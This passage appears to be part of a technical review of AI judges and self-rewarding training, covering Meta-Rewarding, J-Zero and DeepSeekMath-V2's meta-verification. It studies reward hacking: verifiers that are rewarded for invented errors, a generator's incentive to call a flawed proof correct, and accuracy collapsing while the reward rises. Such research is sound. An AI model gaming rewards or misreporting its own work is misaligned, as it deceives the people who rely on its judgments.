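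Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

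The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these errors may be defensible, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

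Whether a panel beats a single judge is less clear. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member on the main dataset and worse on the others. On Colombian law, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. But *SynthAVE* (2026) found that a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations outperformed every member at checking product labels, although it was worth only about 2.6 votes. The results probably differ because voting helps when the judges are about equally good, but weaker judges can outvote a much better one. Identifying the best judge takes labelled examples, and without them a panel is probably the safer choice.

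Mixing model families reduces the overlap, but the amount varies between studies. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, while Kohli found a difference of only 0.05. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models using probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

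The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. Two judges that each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3, will both accept 3.7% of them. Two judges that each accept 20%, with a correlation of only 0.2, will both accept 7.2%.

A mixed panel is more useful against errors that only one member makes than against errors the members share. Self-preference is partly an individual error, since there is no reason to expect the other judges to favour the same author. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of judges from five model families, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or rose, though some bias remained.

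### Judging the judgments

A panel only counts votes, so it gives a well-reasoned judgment the same weight as a careless one. A meta-judge can read the reasons behind each judgment and, without any training, choose the best one, combine several into a new verdict, or discard those that look unreliable.

Silva and colleagues describe a study of untrained meta-judges by Li and colleagues (2025), in which several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored judgments against a rubric. The system combined their scores by averaging, voting or discussion, and kept only the judgments that scored above a threshold. On JudgeBench, the share of correct judgments was more than 15% higher after filtering than before, and about 8% higher than with a single meta-judge.

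Accuracy after filtering doesn't account for the work left without a verdict. Suppose 70 of 100 judgments are correct, and a meta-judge keeps 60, of which 51 are correct. Accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, but 40 pieces of work no longer have a verdict, and 19 of the discarded judgments were correct. Filtering is acceptable if a person can decide the remaining cases, or if the system only needs a clean set of training examples. It is less useful when every paper needs a decision.

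Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether meta-judges reduce bias. In one version the meta-judge selected the best judgment, and in another it wrote its own conclusion from all of them. They tested for bias from position, length, a stated majority opinion and written-out reasoning. Overall, the meta-judges were about as biased as single judges, with only modest improvements in position bias.

This is roughly what the evidence on shared errors would predict. If every judgment in the pool favors the longer answer, a meta-judge that selects among them can't choose the shorter one. A meta-judge that writes its own verdict can, but it may also be biased toward longer answers. Meta-judges can also be biased in how they evaluate the judgments themselves, and training can increase these biases.

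A judge's reasons are worth reading mainly because a correct verdict can rest on a wrong critique. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), judges examined the steps of AI agents that handled customer requests or analysed data. Whenever a judge reported an error, an experienced data scientist checked whether the step was wrong and whether the judge had explained why.

| Judge | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | No error there |
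|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 250 | 112 | 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 157 | 109 | 187 |
| Qwen3-235B | 148 | 68 | 32 |
| All | 555 | 289 | 287 |

In 844 of 1,131 cases (75%), the judges correctly said that a step contained an error, but in about a third of these their explanation was wrong or inadequate. A benchmark that checks only verdicts would count all 844 as successes, although a generator that received the critiques would often have tried to fix the wrong thing.

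Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of its reports that were right in both respects from 35% to 58%. Qwen3-235B reached 60% but found far fewer of the real errors. Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable at the time, because the human checkers could see how each run ended and the judges could not. The checkers reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged, so the number of errors that all three judges missed is unknown.

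Pisupati and colleagues then tried using the human assessments without training any model. They put 20 earlier critiques into the prompt of a judge that could ask a customer-service agent to retry a step. The agent completed slightly more tasks when the checkers had fully approved all 20 critiques. Poor critiques, or an equal mix of good and poor ones, did not reliably improve its performance.

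## Training a model on assessments of its own judgments

Pisupati and colleagues added approved critiques to a prompt, which leaves the judge's weights unchanged. Training with DPO changes them, but it needs thousands of judgments marked as better or worse, and expert marking is slow and expensive. In meta-rewarding, a model marks the judgments instead. In the best-known version, the same model writes the answers, judges them, and then judges its own judgments.

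### A model that scores its own answers

Meta-Rewarding grew out of a simpler method from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama 2 70B largely on preference pairs that the model had produced itself. The model was first fine-tuned on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, it wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5, three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, unless the two scores were equal. Training on these pairs with DPO produced an updated model, which wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

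Yuan and colleagues tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.4%, 20.4% and 23.0% over three rounds of self-training. The last gain was about half the size of the one before. Some of the improvement may come from longer answers, since their average length more than doubled over the first two rounds. The models didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

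The model also became a somewhat better judge. Yuan and colleagues measured how often it ranked two answers in the same order as people did. The rate was 65.1% for a version trained without examples of judging. Training on those examples raised it to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training raised it to 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from data that people had ranked. The last three percentage points seem to be a side effect of generally better instruction-following, since self-training added no new examples of judging.

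This side effect may not improve the judge enough for it to keep up with the generator. As the answers improve, the differences between them shrink, and the judge has to get better at telling them apart. If it gives all four answers to a prompt a 5, that prompt produces no training pair. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that self-rewarding levels off so quickly because the judge doesn't improve enough. That is plausible, but the gains could also shrink because the model has less knowledge left that it could use better.

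### Pairs of answers

Wu and colleagues released Meta-Rewarding as a preprint in 2024 and published it at the EMNLP conference in 2025. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is about a ninth the size of the model Yuan and colleagues used, and fine-tuned it on the same kind of judging examples. They then ran four rounds of training with 5,000 prompts each.

In each round, the model writes seven answers to every prompt and judges each answer 11 times. A judgment is a short explanation followed by a score out of 5, with one point for each level of a rubric that runs from "relevant" to "impeccably tailored". An answer's final score is the average score from its valid judgments. A full round produces about 35,000 answers and 385,000 judgments.

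Simply pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest would make answers longer every round, because the judge favours length. Wu and colleagues therefore treat answers with similar scores as equally good and use length to choose among them. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the preferred answer is the shortest one with a score between

$$(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad S_{\max}$$

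and the rejected answer is the longest one with a score between

$$S_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets the width of these two tiers, and $\rho = 0$ turns off the length control. If the scores of seven answers range from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho = 0.4$, the top tier starts at 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.8 = 4.4, and the bottom tier ends at 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 4.2. The following example uses invented lengths to show how the choice changes.

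| Average score | Length (characters) | By score alone | With length tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 2,600 | Preferred | |
| 4.6 | 2,100 | | |
| 4.5 | 1,700 | | Preferred |
| 4.3 | 1,500 | | |
| 4.1 | 2,400 | | Rejected |
| 3.9 | 1,200 | | |
| 3.8 | 1,600 | Rejected | |

When the preferred and rejected answers are chosen by score alone, the preferred answer is 1,000 characters longer. When the tiers are used to control for length, it is 700 characters shorter than the rejected one, but the difference in score falls from 1.0 to 0.4, so the two answers differ less in quality.

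### Pairs of judgments

For each prompt, the system trains the judge using the answer whose 11 scores vary the most. If the scores range from 2 to 5, some of the judgments must be wrong, whereas if all 11 are 4, there is little basis for preferring one judgment to another.

The model then acts as meta-judge. It is given the prompt, the answer, the rubric and two of the judgments, and picks the judgment that applies the rubric more accurately. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and the meta-judge compares each pair in both orders, so one prompt takes up to 110 comparisons. The meta-judge has no reference answer and no information that the judge lacked, so the method can only work if comparing two judgments is easier than writing a good one, which is the generation–verification gap applied to judging.

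Swapping the order deals with much of the position bias. Wu and colleagues also weight each win by how rare wins from that position are:

$$\omega_1 = \frac{\text{wins from second place}}{\text{all wins}}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{\text{wins from first place}}{\text{all wins}}$$

Here $\omega_1$ is the credit a judgment gets for winning when presented first, and $\omega_2$ is the credit for winning when presented second. Suppose the judgment presented first wins 70% of all comparisons, so that $\omega_1 = 0.3$ and $\omega_2 = 0.7$. If judgment A beats judgment B in both orders, A gets 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 and B gets nothing. If whichever judgment is presented first wins both times, A and B get 0.3 each.

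When both orders produce a verdict, the weights can't change which of the two judgments comes out ahead, because a split always gives them equal credit. The weights do set how strongly a split pulls the two ratings together. They can also matter when the program can read only one of the verdicts, since A then gets 0.7 for winning when shown second but 0.3 for winning when shown first.

These credits fill a table in which $B_{mn}$ is the total credit of judgment $m$ against judgment $n$. The system turns the table into Elo ratings $\varepsilon$ by finding the values that maximise

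$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n)}}$$

Co-Scientist updates its ratings after every match, but this method fits them all at once, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter. The highest-rated judgment becomes the preferred one of a pair, and the lowest-rated becomes the rejected one. The meta-judge favoured long judgments, so Wu and colleagues drop any pair whose preferred judgment exceeds a length limit.

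DPO then trains the model on both sets of pairs together. The pairs of answers train it as a generator, and the pairs of judgments train it as a judge. The model gets no direct training as a meta-judge, but its behaviour in that role also changes because all three roles share the same weights.

### What the meta-judge added

Wu and colleagues compared Meta-Rewarding with a version of Self-Rewarding that used the same base model and also had length tiers. The AlpacaEval figures below are length-adjusted win rates. Arena-Hard is a set of harder requests.

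| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Self-Rewarding | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding | 25.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 29.1% |

The untrained model scored 22.9% on AlpacaEval and 20.6% on Arena-Hard. Meta-Rewarding raised the AlpacaEval score to 39.4%, a large gain for an 8B model in 2024, but Self-Rewarding with length control achieved about three-quarters of that gain without a meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding was slightly ahead after round 3, and the 95% intervals after round 4 overlap (25.3% to 29.5% for Self-Rewarding, 26.8% to 31.2% for Meta-Rewarding).

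The AlpacaEval lead also grew at an odd time, from 0.6 points after round 3 to 3.9 points in round 4, although the judge received no training of its own in either round. The two methods used different length settings in round 4, with $\rho = 0.4$ for Meta-Rewarding and 0.1 for Self-Rewarding. Self-Rewarding reached 35.8% with $\rho = 0.3$, so the difference probably doesn't explain the whole lead. But the settings also differed in rounds 2 and 3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the meta-judge.

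GPT-4 scored the answers on both benchmarks. The adjustment for length removes one known bias, but other preferences that the two models share would still raise the score. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and reached the same conclusion as GPT-4. Wu and colleagues report no such human check.

A larger judge did not always give better results. When Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a separate model trained to score responses, to choose the pairs of answers, the first round ended at 24.6% instead of 27.9%. They suspect that Starling gives higher scores to long answers.

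### Whether the judge improved

The meta-judge is meant to improve the judge, so judging accuracy tests it more directly than the quality of the answers does. In one test, each judge ranked seven answers from the untrained model, and GPT-4 then compared the top-ranked answer with the bottom-ranked one. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the judge, excluding ties.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
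|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | 59.6% | 60.0% | 72.7% | 78.4% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 68.8% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 79.3% |

Training on judgments seems to have made the judge improve sooner. After round 2 it led the Self-Rewarding judge, which had no such training, by 12 points, but by round 4 the Self-Rewarding judge had almost caught up. With ties counted as half, the final figures are 64.5% for the judge trained on judgments and 64.4% for the Self-Rewarding judge.

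Each judge chose its own pairs in that test, so the judges didn't face the same questions. After round 4, the Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of a fixed set of 170 pairs, with ties again counting as half, and the Self-Rewarding judge agreed on 53.0%. The untrained model agreed on 56.0%. The Meta-Rewarding judge's improvement over the untrained model is two or three pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

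The judge is weak, since guessing would score 50% on that test. It can still train a better generator, probably because training uses answers from the top and bottom of a group of seven rather than random pairs. The difference between those answers is usually larger, and the judge is right more often.

Agreement with human rankings rose from 62.8% before training to 66.6% after round 2, then fell to 63.0% after round 4. Wu and colleagues suggest that the judge had adapted to the model's own answers, which increasingly differed from the human-written answers in this test. If so, that is a drawback for a judge of research, which also has to assess work by people and other models.

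### How the meta-judge went wrong

Initially, when two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, this rose to 98%. The two scores then predicted its verdicts almost completely, so reading the explanations added almost nothing.

The shared weights probably made this worse. In the first round, the meta-judge mildly preferred high scores, so more high-scoring judgments became the preferred examples in the training pairs. DPO then made the model more likely to write such judgments and, because the same weights were used for the meta-judge, apparently also more likely to choose them in that role. After two rounds, the average score for a fixed set of answers had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which leaves little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one.

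Although the rubric allows only whole points, the judge gave scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, which preserved some of the differences between answers near the top of the scale.

The meta-judge's position bias also grew. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the one presented first 48% of the time at the start and 88% after one round. Presenting both orders turns most of these verdicts into ties, which prevents a systematic error but leaves little to learn from. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in rounds 1 and 2, then used only pairs of answers in rounds 3 and 4. They name the meta-judge's position bias as an obstacle to further progress.

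Silva and colleagues conclude from work of this kind that meta-judging mostly checks whether judgments are consistent, not whether they are true. The results fit that description, because the model could not have learned from the procedure that an average of 4.7 was too high.

Their survey also covers a closely related method, Self-Rationalization, by Trivedi and colleagues (2024). A judge writes several judgments of the same answer and is then trained with DPO on pairs of them. The preferred judgment can be the one that matches a known correct score, the one that gives the most common score, or the one that a meta-judge ranks higher. Only the first option uses information from outside the model. The trained judge's explanations won 62% of comparisons, and training worked better on pairs with a larger difference between the two judgments.

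No one seems to have independently rerun Meta-Rewarding yet. Li and colleagues' filtering study, *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025), left training on the meta-judges' scores to future work. *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS* (2025) compares its results only with the published Meta-Rewarding figures. Its method uses several open models instead of one, and it reached 42.6% on AlpacaEval and 31.9% on Arena-Hard with the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct base as Meta-Rewarding. Using other models may therefore help at least as much as using a meta-judge, though the two methods also differ in their training data.

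### Answers that become too similar

Researchers have rerun Self-Rewarding on newer models and found a problem that a better judge wouldn't necessarily solve. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers in each round. The difference between the two scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

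One model writes both answers, so when it improves, the rejected answers improve too. DPO learns from the contrast within a pair, and Wang and colleagues show that this part of the training signal has an upper limit:

$$\left\|\nabla \log \pi(y^{+}) - \nabla \log \pi(y^{-})\right\| \le C\,\left\|h^{+} - h^{-}\right\|$$

The left side is the difference between two adjustments, one that would make the preferred answer $y^{+}$ more likely and one that would make the rejected answer $y^{-}$ more likely. On the right, $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers, and $C$ depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the two adjustments cancel out and the model stops learning, however accurately the judge ranks the answers.

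Wang and colleagues address this by taking the preferred and rejected answers from different points in training. The rejected answer usually comes from the original model. For the preferred answer, they train a temporary copy of the model one step ahead and use its best answer if that scores higher. With the same amount of computation, this method reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for ordinary Self-Rewarding. On Arena-Hard, a 7B Qwen model scored 34.4 with this method and 21.5 with ordinary Self-Rewarding.

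These leads are much larger than the one Wu and colleagues report for their meta-judge, although the base models and starting data differ. The leads suggest that shrinking contrast between paired answers, and not just a weak judge, limits self-rewarding. Meta-Rewarding should have the same problem because it also takes both answers from the current model, and its length tiers reduce the contrast further.

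### Pairs whose order is known in advance

A judge can also learn from pairs in which one answer is deliberately made worse. In Self-Taught Evaluators, a 2024 method from Meta, a model writes both answers and then judges them. It is trained only on the judgments that pick the intended winner. The correct verdict is set when the answers are written, so the method needs no meta-judge, and a preference for high scores or long explanations can't change it.

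According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), training a Llama 3 70B judge on assessments of its own judgments raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, from 75.4% to 88.3%. That matched the best models trained on human preferences. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) applied a similar method to an 11B model that judges answers about images, and raised its accuracy on another benchmark from 38% to 51%.

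A deliberately inferior answer may be easier to spot than a natural mistake. A filter that checks only the verdict also keeps judgments that reach the right verdict for a bad reason, which were common in *Counsel*. A high score on a judging benchmark may also be a poor guide to the judge's usefulness. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a judge's rank on such benchmarks didn't predict how well it chose the best of several outputs.

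Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, build pairs with a known order in every round of training, so that the judge keeps pace with the generator. One copy of a model sets tasks that the generator finds hard, the generator answers them, and a separate judge scores the answers. The judge learns from two kinds of pairs, and neither depends on its own scores:

- The generator's answer counts as better than the task-setter's answer to the same task, because only the generator has trained to answer well.
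- An answer that the system assembles from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the generator wrote in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. Opus preferred the generator's answer to the task-setter's in 88% of decided comparisons at first, and in about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both. It preferred the assembled answers only 21% of the time in round 1 and less than half the time until round 4, but later 70% to 80% of the time. So in the early rounds, most pairs of the second kind trained the judge on the wrong order. Even so, removing these pairs altogether made the final result worse.

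A control run with a frozen judge shows how much the judge's training contributed. The scores are averages for a 4B generator.

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Trained with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Trained with a judge that also learns | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen judge was enough for most of the improvement. The two runs stayed close for three rounds, then the one with the frozen judge levelled off while the other kept improving through round 10. This is the best support so far for the idea that an untrained judge eventually limits the generator, partly because the first column doesn't depend on a model's judgment. But the effect in that column is only 1.7 points, and models score the open-ended benchmarks.

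The phrase "zero data" in the full title of *J-Zero* is not strictly accurate, because its judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a model already trained on a large collection of preferences. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that many methods that do without labelled preferences still rely on people for the initial fine-tuning, the prompts or the format of the judgments. Meta-Rewarding, for example, began with judging examples based on human rankings.

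### When the judge drifts along with the generator

J-Zero updates its judge deliberately, whereas the judge in Self-Rewarding changes as a side effect of training the generator, because the two share weights. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, ran Self-Rewarding on four small models and used GPT-5 as an outside judge of how safe their answers were. Three models improved, but Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4% on this measure in three rounds. The prompts were ordinary and the scores had not been altered.

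Whether training helps seems to depend heavily on how reliable the judge is at the start. Llama 3.1 8B's initial verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and training improved the model. Zhu and colleagues then flipped some of its correct verdicts before training. When this lowered agreement to about 81%, three rounds of training brought almost no gain, and at 72% the quality of the answers fell by 13.3 points. The 3B model had started at about 72% without any flipped verdicts. The level of agreement at which training stops helping varies with the model and the task.

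Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a frozen copy of the judge to find out how the damage spreads. Both versions made the same first update, in which bad verdicts did little harm. Over the next two rounds, at 72% initial agreement, quality fell by a further 12.8 points with the shared judge and by 0.1 with the frozen one. Nearly all the damage came in these later rounds, after the generator's training had made the shared judge worse at producing the next round's training pairs.

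They also tested a way to keep a shared judge stable. Before each round, they worked out which changes to the weights would alter the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, and during training they halved the part of every update in those directions. For the 3B model, this raised the final result from 45.4% to 84.4%, still slightly below its starting point. For the three models that were already improving, it lowered the final result by at most 0.3 points.

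*J-Zero* found that freezing the judge held the generator back, while Zhu and colleagues found that it prevented a collapse. The two results are compatible. J-Zero's judge has its own weights and learns from pairs whose order doesn't depend on its verdicts, so it can correct its mistakes. The judge in Self-Rewarding shares the generator's weights, receives no such correction, and changes only as a by-product of the generator's training. Meta-Rewarding is between the two, because it trains the judge deliberately but the corrections come from the same model.

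Another option is to leave the judge's weights alone and improve the criteria it applies. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) does this with one frozen 9B model that acts as judge, adversary and reward optimiser. The trained generator scored 0.521, compared with 0.418 when the reward stayed fixed. The gain was almost as large as in a version graded by a GPT model. Freezing the weights rules out the kind of drift that Zhu and colleagues observed, but the model's blind spots remain in every role.

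### A few known answers

On mathematics problems, rewards from a judge without an answer key can, for a while, improve a model about as much as rewards from an answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a model for 100 steps of GRPO with different rewards and tested it on 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with rewards from a judge that took its own uncertainty into account, and to 76.9% with rewards from an answer key. Random rewards raised it only to 72.8%, so the judge's verdicts must have carried information about correctness.

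*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses as its reward the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a solution is correct. Despite the name, the method has no meta-judge. A 4B model that judged its own solutions to school mathematics problems improved from about 30% accuracy to over 90%, almost exactly matching a copy trained with the answer key. Freezing the judge instead of letting it change with the generator made little difference, which suggests that drift matters less when solutions are easy to check. With much more training, however, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

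Showing the judge the correct answers to 1% of the training problems prevented most of this collapse, and showing it 10% kept accuracy stable. These answers are unusually easy to supply, because the answer to a school problem is a single number. For research papers or long proofs, supplying even 1% would require experts to check the judge's work in detail.

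## Training a verifier to report only real errors

The Chinese company DeepSeek paid for this kind of expert checking to train a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs and then graded the verifier's criticisms of proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*).

### The right score for an invented reason

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any errors, and ends with a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. For training data, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, had a model write and refine proofs, and asked experts to score a random sample. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verifier for matching the experts:

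$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the expert's. A second factor, $R_{\text{format}}$, is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Neither factor depends on whether the analysis is true. If a proof is wrong, the verifier can make up an error, give the proof a 0 and receive the full reward.

Strong models often reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *AdvancedMathBench* includes 888 model-written proofs that experts analysed from beginning to end. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an analysis that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation.

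### Grading the criticism

Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, which checks whether the errors that a verifier reports exist and justify its score. Experts graded analyses by the first version of the verifier, and a meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the errors it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all real, it gets 1, unless it misdescribes something or gives a score that doesn't fit the errors. The verifier's reward then becomes

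$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by $x - y$ without ruling out $x = y$. The mistake is fatal, so the expert's score is 0. The table shows what five possible analyses would earn, assuming the meta-verifier grades them correctly.

| The verifier's analysis | Its score | Reward without $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward with $R_{\text{meta}}$ |
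|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the division by $x - y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Objects to a missing case that the proof in fact covers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes both objections | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Points out the division but gives half marks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds no errors | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the last factor, training reinforces the first three analyses equally. With it, the accurate one earns the most.

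The last analysis gets no reward because its score is wrong. The meta-verifier would give it full marks, since it is instructed to accept any analysis that finds no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Meta-verification therefore catches reports of nonexistent errors, but catching missed errors depends on $R_{\text{score}}$ and on someone having scored the proof correctly.

Even together, the two factors don't reward the verifier for finding every error. If a proof contains three fatal errors, the verifier gets the full reward for naming one of them. One error is enough to justify rejecting the proof, but a generator repairing it may need several rounds of criticism before the verifier names the other two.

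### Paying the generator to admit mistakes

Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the generator's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

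$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. In $R_Z$, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how closely the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the grade for the errors that the generator reports. The rewards below assume that the format is right and the verifier makes no mistakes.

| Proof | Generator's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
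| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| Wrong | Fatally flawed, with a real error named | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Wrong | Fatally flawed, with an invented error | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 |

The generator gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting an error and 1 for fixing it, so it does best when it finds and fixes its mistakes before it answers.

A generator that suspects a mistake in its proof but can't locate it may still earn more reward by claiming the proof is correct. Suppose the generator thinks its proof is correct with probability $p$ and, if it isn't, could name a real error with probability $q$. Leaving aside the middle score of 0.5, calling the proof correct earns $0.24p$ on average for self-assessment, and calling it flawed earns $0.24(1-p)q$. A generator that can always find the error ($q = 1$) should admit a flaw whenever $p$ is below 50%. If it finds the error only half the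 time, it should admit one only when $p$ is below a third.

A model supplies all of these scores during the generator's training. If the verifier wrongly accepts a proof and the generator also labels it correct, the generator receives the full reward of 1.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improves, its remaining errors become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first had the verifier suggest possible errors for the experts to check, and then automated the labelling:

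1. The verifier analyses each new proof $n$ times.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every analysis that reports errors $m$ times. The analysis counts as confirmed if a majority of these assessments support it.
3. The system takes the lowest score that any analysis gave. If at least $k$ analyses with that score are confirmed, it becomes the proof's label. If no reported error holds up in any analysis, the label is 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

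Suppose $k = 2$ and, of eight analyses, five find nothing wrong with the proof and three give it a 0. If the meta-verifier confirms two of those three, the label is 0. If it confirms only one, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert, and if it confirms none, the label is 1. A majority vote among the eight analyses would have accepted the proof in all three cases.

The procedure depends on the generation–verification gap, the expectation that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. The validator that Nie and colleagues trained for OSVerify relies on the same gap.

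The label 1 is less reliable because it depends on the verifier finding no errors. If the verifier can't detect an error, running more analyses won't reveal it. The flawed proof then enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept similar proofs.

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't say how often the two agreed.

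### What the grades and competitions show

After training with $R_{\text{meta}}$, the meta-verifier's average grade for the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy at scoring proofs stayed the same. Some increase was expected because the meta-verifier had also supplied the training reward. The verifier could also raise its grade by reporting fewer errors, since an analysis that reports none counts as reasonable. The unchanged accuracy suggests this is not the main explanation, because a verifier that had stopped reporting errors would have scored many wrong proofs incorrectly. But experts did not grade the analyses before and after training, so it is unclear how many invented errors disappeared.

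The competition results don't have this problem, because experts graded the final proofs.

| Competition | Fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 is higher than the best human contestant's 90. The two 2024 contests took place about a year before the model's release, so its training data may have included some of their solutions.

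These scores required a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each of them 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, and wrote a revised proof for every pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search ended after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 analyses.

The proofs for the fully solved problems all passed every check. On the others, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own work. These results are limited to 24 problems, but they are better evidence of reliable verification than the rise to 0.96, because the experts' grades were independent of the meta-verifier.

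Shao and colleagues did not run the ablations that would show which parts of the method mattered. They don't report competition results for a generator whose verifier was trained without $R_{\text{meta}}$, for a generator trained without the self-assessment reward, or for a verifier trained only on human labels. The strong base model and the long search could account for much of the success.

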